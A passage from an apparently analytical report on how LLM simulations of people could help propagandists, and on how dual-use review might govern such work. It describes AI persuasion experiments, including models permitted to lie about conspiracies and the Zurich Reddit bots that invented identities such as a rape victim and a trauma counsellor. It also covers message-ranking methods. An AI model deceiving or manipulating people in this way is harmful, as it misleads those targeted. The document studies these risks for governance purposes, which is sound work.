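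The 0.85 figure probably overstates the accuracy a propagandist would get. It comes from 70 experiments on many subjects, while variants of a single message differ much less from one another, so they are harder to rank. The gain also shrinks with σ, so if none of the drafts moves anyone much, choosing the best one adds little.

Some errors also change how the messages rank. Li and Ji rewrote three of the climate messages to weaken or reverse their persuasive force. The simulated effects on beliefs and policy support generally fell when the message argued the other way, as they should, but the effects on actions followed no consistent pattern. Removing the persuasive force of the message about scientific consensus raised its simulated effect on action by 3.5 points, while reversing it lowered the effect by 1.3 points. The models seem to predict people's actions from their beliefs. Belief and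 action correlated at 0.11 among the real participants, but at 0.39 in the basic simulation. An attacker who wants people to stay at home on election day therefore has less reason to trust a simulated ranking than one who wants to change their opinion of a candidate.

An attacker, such as one running an AI swarm, can use live reactions to correct a simulation's mistakes, and each failed draft wastes only a few posts. But once real reactions are available, the simulation may add little. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* reports that, in one estimate of average dietary intake, combining simulated answers with real ones improved precision as much as adding about 14% more real respondents would have. A cruder way of combining them made the estimate less precise.

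An honest policymaker is often in a worse position. A government can't introduce five versions of a national benefit and withdraw four soon afterwards. Like the health department in the vaccination example, it also needs to know the size of an effect. An exaggerated estimate can spoil even a proper trial. The number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the expected effect, so a planner who relied on an effect exaggerated 4.9 times would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required. The trial would then probably miss a real effect, and the government might abandon a policy that works.

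Inaccuracy therefore protects much more against attacks that depend on predicting behaviour or the dynamics of a whole society than against the cheap screening of messages. Honest users still suffer the full disadvantage of inaccurate results.

### What an attacker could use instead

Published polls are free to read, and in the Senate races they were more accurate than the simulation. Simulations also do best on questions that pollsters already ask, where an attacker could look up the answer instead. In an earlier Verasight report, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that a synthetic survey came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions.

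A private survey can cover new questions. According to QOSHE's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* (2026), one provider charges tens of thousands of dollars to survey 1,000 people for ten minutes. A state agency or a national campaign can afford this but a small group of activists cannot, so simulation is most useful to groups with little money. Such groups also tend to have the smallest audiences. A covert operator who commissioned a survey would also risk exposure.

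Older statistical methods are another alternative. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents a simulator that needs no interviews and runs on a laptop. The paper measures error as the share of answers that would have to change for the simulated results to match the real ones. On new questions from survey families the simulator had seen, its error was 4.5%, compared with 5.1% for a plain statistical model based on demographics and 5.6% for assuming that every group matched the national figure. The improvement over both was only about one answer in 100. On entirely new questions, the simulator's error was 4.7%, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, so a user who runs it locally to avoid monitoring loses some accuracy.

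Live tests on a social media platform, like those the Chinese operators proposed for Facebook, are inexpensive and measure real reactions. But they leave traces, so simulation would be most useful before launch, to weed out drafts that might expose the operation or insult its audience.

Simulations could also help where the alternatives are poor, for example in a closed country where a foreign operator cannot commission a survey or buy advertisements. But *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* notes that models usually forecast opinion best in Western, English-speaking and richer countries, where polls are plentiful. Simulations therefore tend to be least accurate in the places where they could add the most. A government could narrow this accuracy gap if it holds police records and surveys of its own population, but an outside operator could not.

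### Whether a better message changes minds

A correct ranking of messages is of little use to a malicious user if even the best message has no effect. Conversation with a language model can change beliefs, at least under experimental conditions. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The researchers told the models they could lie. Average belief moved substantially in both directions, and participants who heard arguments for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and reported greater trust in AI.

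Several findings suggest that the danger is limited. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. Later corrections reversed the effect. Arguments against the conspiracy had a large positive effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while arguments for it had little effect. However, a propagandist could run an open-weight model without the accuracy instruction, and there may be nobody to correct its claims.

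The persuasion in these experiments came from conversations in which the model could answer each person's doubts, and it required no simulated audience. The participants had agreed to take part, whereas an influence operation has to win people's attention first. DiResta considers the effect of such operations on public opinion an open question but accepts that generative AI can increase their quantity and quality.

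Propaganda may not be meant to change opinions. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University about their study of Storm-1516, a Russian campaign. Over a year and a half, the study, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, followed 11 invented stories of corruption by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. In one, his wife had bought a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery.

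In the week after its release, each of these stories accounted for an average of about 8% of the posts on X that mentioned Zelenskyy. The researchers identified the relevant posts by looking for telltale words such as "Cartier" or "yacht", which almost nobody had used in connection with him before the stories appeared. Linvill argues that getting people to talk about a story can be as powerful as persuading them, because policymakers may mistake what people are talking about for what they believe.

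The 8% measures attention rather than belief, because posts that mock or debunk the jewellery story also contain the word "Cartier". It does show that a campaign can redirect part of a public conversation by paying influencers to pass on invented stories. Warren and Linvill do not describe any simulated audience, and a campaign that can release a new story every few weeks learns from the public's reaction which ones catch on.

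An operator who wants attention would need a simulation to predict what people will respond to, which may be easier than predicting what will convince them. Münker and colleagues trained a separate model to predict whether a given X user would reply to a given post. It was right about 97% of the time in English and 70% in German, compared with 50% for guessing. The English figure probably overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers counted every post without a reply as ignored by the user, including posts the user may never have seen. Some of that accuracy may therefore reflect which politicians a user follows, which anyone can look up.

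## Criteria for weighing a study's benefits against its possible misuse

Even with a good estimate of uplift, someone has to weigh a study's possible misuse against its benefits to decide whether researchers should carry it out or publish it. They usually have to do this before anyone knows how large either will be. Biologists have worked on criteria for such decisions since the early 2000s, and some researchers now apply their ideas to AI.

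### The life-science model

The best-known early criteria come from the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, published in 2004. Biologists know it as the Fink report, after the geneticist Gerald Fink, who chaired the committee behind it. The committee picked out seven kinds of experiment that scientists and doctors should discuss before anyone carries them out or publishes them in full. These "experiments of concern" would:

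- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- make a microbe resistant to useful drugs
- make a microbe more harmful, or a harmless one harmful
- make a microbe spread more easily
- change which species it can infect
- help it escape diagnosis or detection
- help someone turn a microbe or toxin into a weapon

The committee meant the list to trigger a review, not a ban. It reasoned that even the experiments most open to misuse might improve public health or defence, and that forbidding them without an assessment could leave people less able to detect and resist an attack.

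The committee also discussed published experiments. Many scientists thought that a paper on synthesising poliovirus added little to virology and gave a terrorist no obvious advantage. The Australian mousepox experiment carried a greater risk, but local officials and the editors of the *Journal of Virology* judged that the fight against disease needed the information. The committee called such judgements "qualitative and case-by-case", and therefore preferred self-governance by scientists to regulation. It added that US rules would give little protection unless other countries adopted similar ones.

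Later US policies on "dual-use research of concern" attached criteria of this kind to federal funding. The version that the United States Government (2024) issued in May 2024 has two categories. For Category 1, reviewers work through three questions:

1. Does the research involve a listed pathogen or toxin? The list consists mainly of those that the government already regulates as severe threats and those that laboratories must handle under high containment.
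2. Can experts reasonably anticipate one of nine outcomes, such as easier transmission or resistance to treatment?
3. Could someone misapply the results, with "no, or only minor, modification", to pose a significant threat to health, agriculture, the environment or national security?

Research falls into Category 1 only if the answer to all three questions is yes. Work that could produce an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic falls into Category 2, which has stricter oversight.

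Experts "reasonably anticipate" an outcome if they expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". They do not have to be confident, but outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely do not count. This standard applies to what the experiment will produce. The policy sets no comparable standard for how likely misuse is, since the third question requires only that someone could misuse the results.

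The question about listed pathogens takes by far the least effort to answer. A biologist can check the list for the microbe's name and, if it isn't there, usually stop.

### What happened to the US policy

On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, the White House issued an executive order giving its science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The office missed the deadline (Reason, 2025), and the replacement appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

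In the new policy, the United States Government (2026) describes a "shift from the previous list-based approach to a risk-based approach". The policy keeps a list of seven outcomes, similar to those in the Fink report, but has no list of pathogens. Research with any biological agent counts as "dangerous gain-of-function" research if it both seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving a listed outcome, and could cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that impairs the health system. The government will not fund such research. Research that might meet the definition needs a review to make sure it does not.

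The policy leaves unclear how much a study's benefits count. Its main table simply prohibits funding, but a footnote instructs reviewers to weigh any contribution to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines, against the possible harm. A summary from the US health department's preparedness office, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), describes the ban as covering the highest risks "without commensurate benefits". A reviewer could therefore read the policy either as a ban on certain outcomes or as an instruction to balance risks and benefits.

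The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long called for stricter control of risky pathogen research, gave the 2024 policy an A minus and called it "a lot clearer and more specific" than the old guidance, Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in *The New York Times*. He said the ways officials might implement the 2024 policy's replacement "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to an excerpt from *Science* in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

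Tuberculosis research shows how a list of pathogens can affect which studies are restricted. The 2024 policy specifically left the tuberculosis bacterium off its Category 1 list. After the 2025 executive order, funders paused 40 projects as potentially dangerous, about half of them related to tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Critics pointed out that the disease spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, objected to the July policy more generally, warning that shutting down such broadly defined categories of research would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks.

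The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, announced in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the flagged projects would stay paused until it had set its own requirements. The policy gave funding agencies 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance to research institutions.

### Which criteria carry over to simulations of people

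None of these rules covers social simulation. Even in biology, the 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. Anyone who wants criteria for simulations has to adapt these rules.

Brenneis (2025) argues in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research* that safeguards should start early in research because AI is difficult to govern. The article recommends risk assessments, checklists and pre-registration, in which researchers record their plans before they begin. Early safeguards matter for simulations too, because a team cannot recall a simulator that other people have downloaded.

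In *Dual-Use Capabilities of Concern of Biological AI Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and MacKnight (2025) apply lessons from dual-use research to AI models trained on biological data. They assess what a model can do, whereas the Fink committee assessed planned experiments. Assessing capabilities also suits a general-purpose simulator, because its users decide later which people and policies to simulate.

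The researchers' intentions are a poor criterion. Williams-Jones (2026) argues in *When Intent Isn't Enough* that focusing on intent overlooks how harms arise when research circulates and other people repurpose it. Good motives among the developers would not have stopped the campaigner in the earlier vaccination example.

Six other criteria are more useful:

| Criterion | What reviewers would ask | How well it carries over to simulations |
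|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad would a plausible misuse be? | Well, if it includes harm to freedom and dignity as well as health |
| Likelihood | How probable is it that someone will misuse the work? | In principle, but there are few documented cases to estimate from |
| Reversibility | Could anyone undo the harm or withdraw the tool? | Well: a health agency can correct a false claim, but an arrest or deportation may be permanent |
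| Uplift | How much more could a misuser achieve than with the best alternative? | Well, and researchers can partly measure it |
| Availability of defences | Could the people affected protect themselves? | Partly: platforms can look for fake accounts, but not for a message that someone tested in private |
| Distribution | Who would benefit, and who would be harmed? | Well, and it matters more, because the people simulated may have no say |

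The life-science rules already contain several of these criteria. Severity and likelihood appear in both US policies, although the likelihood standards concern an experiment's outcome. Three of the seven experiments in the Fink report would defeat a defence (vaccines, drugs or detection). Reversibility helps explain the stricter treatment of pathogens that could spread uncontrollably. The rules give less attention to who bears the risks and who benefits, perhaps because a pandemic threatens nearly everyone. But a simulation of one ethnic group can endanger that group while all the benefits go to other people.

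The list of pathogens is the hardest part to replace. A microbe's danger depends largely on its biology, which is the same in every laboratory, whereas the danger of a human behaviour usually depends on the circumstances. Staying at home is helpful in an epidemic, but a campaign that persuades people to stay at home on election day keeps them from voting. A simulation's risk can also change with the political situation. A model of where immigrants seek medical care might be harmless under one government and dangerous under the next, so reviewers would need to repeat their assessment when the politics changed.

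Listing vulnerable populations would be a poor substitute because research meant to help refugees would get the most scrutiny, while a simulator of undecided voters would get none.

A list of outcomes suits simulations better. It might include predicting which individuals will protest, imitating a real person without consent, discouraging people from voting, and helping fake accounts escape detection. Such a list would cover the "Rebellion" scenario in *YuLan-OneSim* if users could apply that scenario to real citizens. It would not work for message testing in general, because the people running almost any campaign, whether for vaccines or soap, want to know which message is most effective.

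Germany's Joint Committee on Dual Use has a test that does not rely on a list. In *Key questions for the ethical assessment of security-relevant research*, it tells researchers and ethics committees to consider whether others could directly misuse the results to harm human dignity, life, health, freedom, property or the environment. Harm to freedom or dignity would include repression and impersonation, which the US policies were not designed to address.

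The word "directly" limits what the test covers. A general theory of persuasion needs a lot of further work before anyone could use it to cause harm, but a simulator loaded with profiles of a city's voters is ready to use. Many projects fall in between. If a team publishes its software but keeps the profiles private, committees might disagree about whether misuse would be direct.

### A worked example

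Suppose a team has built a simulator that ranks messages about vaccination and must decide whether to release it to everyone. **All the numbers in this example are invented.** The team compares two quantities:

expected benefit = probability of good use × added effect × people reached

expected harm = probability of misuse × uplift × people reached

The added effect is the counterpart of uplift for a well-meaning user.

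There is a 90% chance that a health department will use the simulator. It would reach 1 million people and choose a message that persuades an extra 0.2% of them to get vaccinated:

0.9 × 0.002 × 1,000,000 = 1,800 vaccinations gained

There is also a 30% chance that a campaign against vaccination will use it. The campaign would reach 2 million people. If the simulator helps it dissuade an extra 0.1% of them, the expected harm is:

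0.3 × 0.001 × 2,000,000 = 600 vaccinations lost

Open release then has a net benefit of 1,200 vaccinations. If the uplift is 0.5 percentage points instead of 0.1, the expected harm rises to 3,000 vaccinations and release causes a net loss of 1,200. Release does more harm than good once the uplift exceeds 0.3 points.

The team could instead give access only to health departments that it has vetted. Suppose this reduces the chance of good use to 70%, because some departments never complete the application, and the chance of misuse to 5%. The net results are:

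| Uplift for the opposing campaign | Open release | Vetted access | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | +1,800 | +1,400 | 0 |
| 0.1 points | +1,200 | +1,300 | 0 |
| 0.3 points | 0 | +1,100 | 0 |
| 0.5 points | −1,200 | +900 | 0 |

Vetted access is better than open release once the uplift exceeds 0.08 points, but this depends on the vetting. If the simulator leaked and the chance of misuse stayed at 30%, vetted access would produce a net loss of 1,600 at an uplift of 0.5 points, which is worse than open release.

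The simulator's uplift is only what the opposing campaign gains beyond what it could achieve without it, but people often count the whole gain. Suppose the real effects of the campaign's drafts have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and correlate with the simulated effects at 0.40. By the earlier formula, using the simulator to pick the best of 100 drafts would gain about 0.5 points over a random choice. Counting all of that as uplift would weigh against open release. But if the campaign could gain 0.4 points by testing drafts cheaply on a social media platform, the uplift is only 0.1 points, and open release has a net benefit.

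The totals also don't show who gains and who loses. The 600 lost vaccinations might all be in one minority community that the campaign targeted, while the 1,800 gained are scattered across a region. That community could then suffer an outbreak. To reflect this, the team would have to give some losses more weight than others, and the formula provides no basis for choosing the weights.

### The objection of false precision

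The inputs to this calculation are guesses. If the team knows only that the chance of misuse is between 10% and 60% and that the uplift is between 0.05 and 0.5 points, the expected harm could be anything from 100 to 6,000 lost vaccinations, compared with a benefit of 1,800. A single figure on a review form would hide this range. A team that wanted approval could also choose favorable inputs without writing anything demonstrably false.

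Asking experts for probabilities helps only a little. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, which collects expert judgements over several rounds, to assess 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts put the probability of catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, at 10% or more within five years if current trends continue. Such estimates can help a government set priorities among broad risks, but they do not show how likely a particular campaign is to misuse a particular simulator.

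A model can also produce an impressive number from an assumption. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving institutions a veto over harmful uses of AI research and includes what it calls a toy model. With the model's default settings and no veto, only about 13% of the responsibility in a chain of six organisations is enforceable. With a veto, the figure is 100%, but only because the model defines it that way. The comparison illustrates the paper's argument that responsibility gets lost in long chains, but it is not evidence that a veto would work.

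### Thresholds, precaution and qualitative grades

**Thresholds** fixed in advance avoid the need to estimate every probability, and they are harder to argue away than a calculation of benefits and harms when a powerful customer wants the product. Sahoo and colleagues would allow a veto when a project crosses such a threshold, for example surveillance of marginalised groups or a violation of international law. The veto would apply to the transfer and deployment of research, not to inquiry or publication.

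It is difficult to decide where to draw a red line. A rule against any simulator that can identify messages harmful to vaccination would prohibit every accurate one, since the same ranking shows which messages help and which harm. A rule against supplying simulations to police forces that target dissidents would be narrower, but someone would still have to decide who counts as a dissident. The Joint Committee on Dual Use (2020) declined to prescribe general ethical criteria or "red lines" and preferred to strengthen scientists' own handling of the risks.

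**Precaution** gives more weight to the worst outcome when nobody knows the probabilities. In a strict version, decision-makers choose the option whose worst plausible result is least bad. Expected value weighs every result by its probability, so a large enough benefit can justify a small chance of disaster. In the example's table, the worst result is −1,200 for open release, 0 for no release and +900 for vetted access. A strictly precautionary team would choose vetted access, and so would a team that calculated expected value with an uplift of 0.1 points. The two teams would disagree if the evidence suggested the uplift was probably close to zero but might be 0.5.

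The case for precaution is strongest when the harm is severe and irreversible and the lost benefit is modest. An engineered pathogen could fit that description, and so could a tool that helps a government choose which protesters to arrest. The case is weaker for a simulator used for vaccination messages, because withholding it can also lead to deaths. The Fink committee's warning about banning experiments without assessing them applies here too.

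**Qualitative grades** come closest to what the Fink committee had in mind. Reviewers rate each criterion as low, medium or high and give their reasons. Reviewers can include harms to dignity or freedom without converting them into lost vaccinations, and readers can see which concern decided the case. But a "medium" likelihood may mean 5% to one reviewer and 40% to another. Reviewers also have no rule for weighing a severe but unlikely harm against a modest but probable benefit.

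A rough calculation can support these judgements if the team starts from the decision it has to make. In the example, the team would only need to know whether the uplift was above or below 0.3 points to choose between open release and no release. To investigate that without exposing anyone to new propaganda, it could use vaccination messages whose effects earlier experiments had already measured. One group of analysts would pick the most damaging messages with the simulator and another group without it, and the team would compare the measured effects of their choices. If the difference were near 0.02 points, even a large error in the other inputs would be unlikely to change the decision. If it were near 0.3, the calculation would not be enough to decide, and the team would have to explain which mistake it was more willing to risk.

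## Who reviews research and what ethics review leaves out

The team with the vaccination simulator could estimate its uplift, weigh the result and release the software without asking anyone's permission. University ethics review boards must approve research on human participants, but their task is to protect the people who take part, and a study of simulated people may have no participants.

### What an ethics review board checks

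In the United States, these committees are called institutional review boards, or IRBs. They follow a federal regulation known as the Common Rule, which the Department of Health and Human Services reproduces in its *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). A board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. It can approve a study, require changes or reject it. Researchers must minimise risks to participants, select them fairly, protect their privacy and usually obtain their informed consent. The board judges whether the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge.

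These requirements apply only to research with "human subjects". A human subject is a living individual whom a researcher intervenes or interacts with to obtain information about them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains, uses, analyses or generates. An LLM agent is not a living individual, so a simulation that uses only invented personas needs no approval under this rule.

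Simulations based on real people are harder to classify. Long interviews like those by Park and colleagues count as interaction, although some interview studies are exempt or need only limited review. Research that only reuses publicly available information is exempt, so a team could build a persona of a named activist from public posts without full review. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* reports that relatively few researchers who use Reddit data seek ethics committee approval.

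Some of these projects might come back under the rule because it also covers research that "generates" identifiable private information. A model that infers a person's health or politics from public posts produces new information about a living individual. But the rule defines private information by the setting in which someone behaved or disclosed something, and a guess based on public posts does not clearly fit that definition. At least every four years, federal agencies must reconsider which analytic techniques generate identifiable private information.

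The rule does not cover some of the users who worry critics most. It applies to research that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates, and it defines research as work designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A campaign that tests slogans on synthetic voters for its own use is not doing research in this sense. The definition also excludes authorised intelligence, homeland security or defence operations, and data analysis done solely for criminal investigations. An immigration agency that simulated responses to its raids might therefore need no board's approval, even if it used records of real people.

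### The long-range effects that boards must ignore

Even when a simulation project comes before a board, under section 46.111(a)(2) of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations the board should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks within its responsibility. The regulation's example is "the possible effects of the research on public policy", which are often the whole purpose of a policy simulation.

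The same provision lets the board count the importance of the expected knowledge in a study's favour. Suppose researchers want to interview immigrants to simulate how they respond to government policies. The board could give the project credit for what it might teach about employment or healthcare. It would check that a leak of the interviews could not expose anyone, but under the provision it should not count the possibility that an enforcement agency will use the finished simulation to plan deportations.

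An ethics board that could reject a study because of its likely effect on policy could also suppress findings that its members dislike. Its members may also know very little about influence operations, even if they know a great deal about consent. These are good reasons to limit the board's role and have a different body judge such effects, but they don't show that judging them is unnecessary.

In practice, boards commonly consider risks to non-participants and their communities, according to HHS's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, although the regulations contain little about such risks. This could protect a relative whom a participant describes in an interview. A board would have to go much further to consider someone whom the police arrest years later with the help of a published simulator.

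### The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI-powered accounts to argue with unwitting members of r/changemyview, a Reddit community of almost 4 million users. Members post an opinion for others to challenge and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind.

According to the researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), software removed posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the personalised condition, a language model inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments. For every post, the system drafted 16 replies. Another language model compared them in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner after a random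 delay, typically about 15 minutes.

| Condition | What the model used | Comments that won a delta (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% (12–23%) |
| Personalised | The post and the poster's inferred traits | 18% (13–25%) |
| Community-aligned | The post, after extra training on comments that had won deltas | 9% (5–14%) |
| Human baseline | – | 3% (2–3%) |

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The percentages for the AI comments cover only the 478 posts that were not later deleted.

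The AI comments received deltas at three to six times the human rate. Inferring the posters' traits made almost no difference, so the most intrusive part of the experiment had little measurable benefit. The other comparisons are less reliable because leaving out deleted posts would make the AI look better than it was if people were more likely to delete a post after an unpersuasive discussion. A delta also records only a change of mind that someone chose to acknowledge in public, and nobody measured whether the change lasted.

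The accounts also invented personal experiences, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of their arguments from the effect of false testimony. In a post reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), the community's moderators listed examples of accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. The researchers said they had checked every comment to make sure it was not harmful.

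### What the committee advised and how the university responded

Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that a University of Zurich researcher submitted the plan to an ethics committee in April 2024 as one of four studies, and the only one involving AI bots. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and recommended telling participants as much as possible and complying fully with Reddit's rules.

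The researchers did not follow this advice. The community bans undisclosed AI content, and its members learned of the experiment only after it was over. The researchers argued that the study would have been unfeasible with disclosure and was important enough to justify breaking the rules. According to the moderators, the university's ethics committee had reviewed a plan for arguments based on people's values, and the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again. The researchers' summary nonetheless describes the study as approved by the committee.

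The team told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025. The moderators complained to the university and asked for a public apology, a review of how the study was approved, stronger oversight of similar projects and steps to prevent publication. They went public in late April, saying the university had replied that it had formally warned the principal investigator but had no legal power to stop publication. The university also considered the risks minimal, and Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes its view that suppressing the results was "not proportionate to the importance of the insights".

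Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Reddit issued formal legal demands against the researchers. In 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, a university spokesperson said that the committee's assessments were recommendations with no legal force, and that the researchers themselves had decided not to publish. The researchers apologised. The committee planned stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

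It remains unclear who was responsible for the study. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the study began, and that none of its researchers or students worked on it while it ran. This account is hard to reconcile with the formal warning. Zurich's data protection commissioner said she did not know whether the university, the faculty or individuals had conducted the research.

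Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, describes how she would have reviewed the plan in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). Researchers may sometimes proceed without consent if the risk is low, no other method can answer the question and the knowledge is worth it. They must then explain the study to participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, much as a researcher needs a school's permission to run a study there. But she doubts she would have foreseen an AI posing as a trauma therapist.

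A board that approves a plan for LLM agents needs a way to check what the agents actually write, and a rule for when a change of method requires a new review. The Zurich committee identified the main problem in advance, but its advice was not binding. Even a binding decision by the university could not easily have controlled someone who no longer worked there.

The experiment provides little evidence about social simulation, because the agents argued with real people. It was closer to a small influence operation. Only the tournament resembled a simulation, since a language model judged the drafts in place of an audience. No condition used an untested draft, so the results cannot show how much selecting drafts this way helped.

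If the researchers had replaced the Reddit users with agents, they would have deceived nobody and broken none of the community's rules. They might have produced a less reliable ranking of persuasive tactics, but a manipulator could still have used it. Under the US rule, an experiment with only invented personas would not have needed a review board's approval.

### Funding that depends on a statement of risks

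Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review considers the harms that IRBs leave out. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, explain how they designed it and report on its first year. A large AI funding programme at the university releases no grant money until the applicants have completed the review. This gives the reviewers some influence over researchers who need funding but would never need an IRB's approval.

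Applicants submit a statement with their grant proposal, often about a page long, on the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They also give principles for reducing those risks and explain how their design follows them. They are asked to consider what would happen if someone else built on the work or a company outside their control copied it. A team proposing to simulate immigrants would have to consider what an enforcement agency might do with the result.

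At least two academics from different fields read each proposal the programme wants to fund. They rate their concern from 1 to 5, point out missing risks and may ask the applicants to respond. The panel can recommend against funding, but the programme makes the final decision.

In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It required a response from all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported every proposal. For 26 of the 35 small projects, panel members raised issues that the applicants had not mentioned.

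In a survey, 58% of responding researchers said the review process had influenced their project's design. The immediate effect may have been smaller, since only four of 16 interviewed researchers could name a specific change. In one substantial change, a team studying buildings considered making privacy its main research question. Other researchers expected changes later because their projects had barely begun. An engineer said the team spent two hours thinking of bad ways to use its technology because it knew a panel would read its statement.

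These results come from the people who created the review, and they rely on what researchers reported about themselves. Some applicants had chosen the grant programme because of the review, so they may have been unusually receptive to it. The study also had no comparison group.

In one case, the panel accepted a weak safeguard. A team developing a stress sensor for workplaces recognised that oppressive employers or governments could use it for surveillance. After discussion with the panel, the team promised to explain the design's privacy features, and why they mattered, in all its papers. But an employer could still copy the sensor and leave those features out. A simulator's developers could make a similar promise about acceptable uses, but they would have just as little control over anyone who copied the code.

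By November 2024, the programme had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, Stanford HAI (2024) told the US National Science Foundation. Deliberate misuse was a risk in 61% of the projects, second only to bias at 80%. These figures don't measure how often the safeguards worked. One team found that others could use its toxicity-prediction model to design poisons. It consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, judged the existing guidance inadequate and returned to the reviewers for help. They then began work on a framework for misuse of AI in biomedicine.

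Some researchers wanted more help with the hardest part, deciding whether a project's benefits outweighed its harms. One in medicine told Bernstein and colleagues that the review process had not helped with this.

### Germany, the European Union and conferences

Germany's committees on security-relevant research can review projects without human participants because they focus on what others could do with the results. The Joint Committee on Dual Use, a body of the German Research Foundation and the national academy Leopoldina, supports local committees at universities and research institutes. A researcher who thinks others could directly misuse a simulator can ask a local committee for advice. Because the Joint Committee sets no fixed limits on research, two local committees could reach different conclusions about the same software. The system depends heavily on researchers recognising the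 danger and reporting it.

Evidence from the European Union suggests that researchers often overlook ethical problems. Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme from 2014 to 2020, required every applicant to complete an ethics checklist with separate entries for misuse and for dual use in the military sense. The European Commission's guidance on misuse also covers behavioural profiling that could lead to discrimination or intimidation, which would fit some simulations of minorities. After the scientific evaluation, outside experts screened most of the proposals selected for funding.

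*Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) compared the applicants' and experts' answers for 4,936 proposals. The applicants identified about 8,000 ethics issues and the experts about 18,300. In the physical sciences and engineering, which included information science, the experts found more than three times as many issues as the applicants.

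The comparison makes applicants look worse than they were because it leaves out the 42% of proposals that raised no issues or already dealt with them adequately. It is also only indirect evidence about misuse, since most of the issues concerned human participants, personal data, animals, safety or work outside the EU. Still, it is a good reason for someone other than the applicant to read the form.

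The experts usually set conditions and very rarely rejected a project on ethical grounds. For two of the three types of grant, more than 99% of the conditions were due only after researchers signed the grant agreement, compared with 26% for European Research Council grants. An early deadline matters more for a simulator than for many other projects, because a team may choose its data and publish its code within months.

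AI conferences intervene even later. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has asked authors to discuss the ethical and social effects of their work. Bernstein and colleagues consider such requirements worthwhile, but point out that they apply only at the end of a project, when researchers have already chosen their models, data and methods. Reviewers can still ask authors to explain a risk or withhold a component, but rejecting a paper does not withdraw code that is already public.

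### Whether a veto would work better

Sahoo and colleagues argue that ethics statements can become a form of "laundering", in which an institution treats a record of its concerns as a substitute for changing its decision. They propose that a committee hold the veto described earlier. They are mainly concerned with military use of AI, but their argument also applies to simulations that police forces or political campaigns might use.

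Stanford's experience supports part of the objection. Many early statements named a risk and argued that it was unlikely, so Bernstein and colleagues began requiring applicants to say what they would do about it. The EU figures also show how much a self-written form can miss. But some Stanford researchers did change their plans after writing a statement for a panel that could delay their funding. The objection is therefore stronger against statements that nobody checks than against those reviewed by an outside reader who can hold up a grant.

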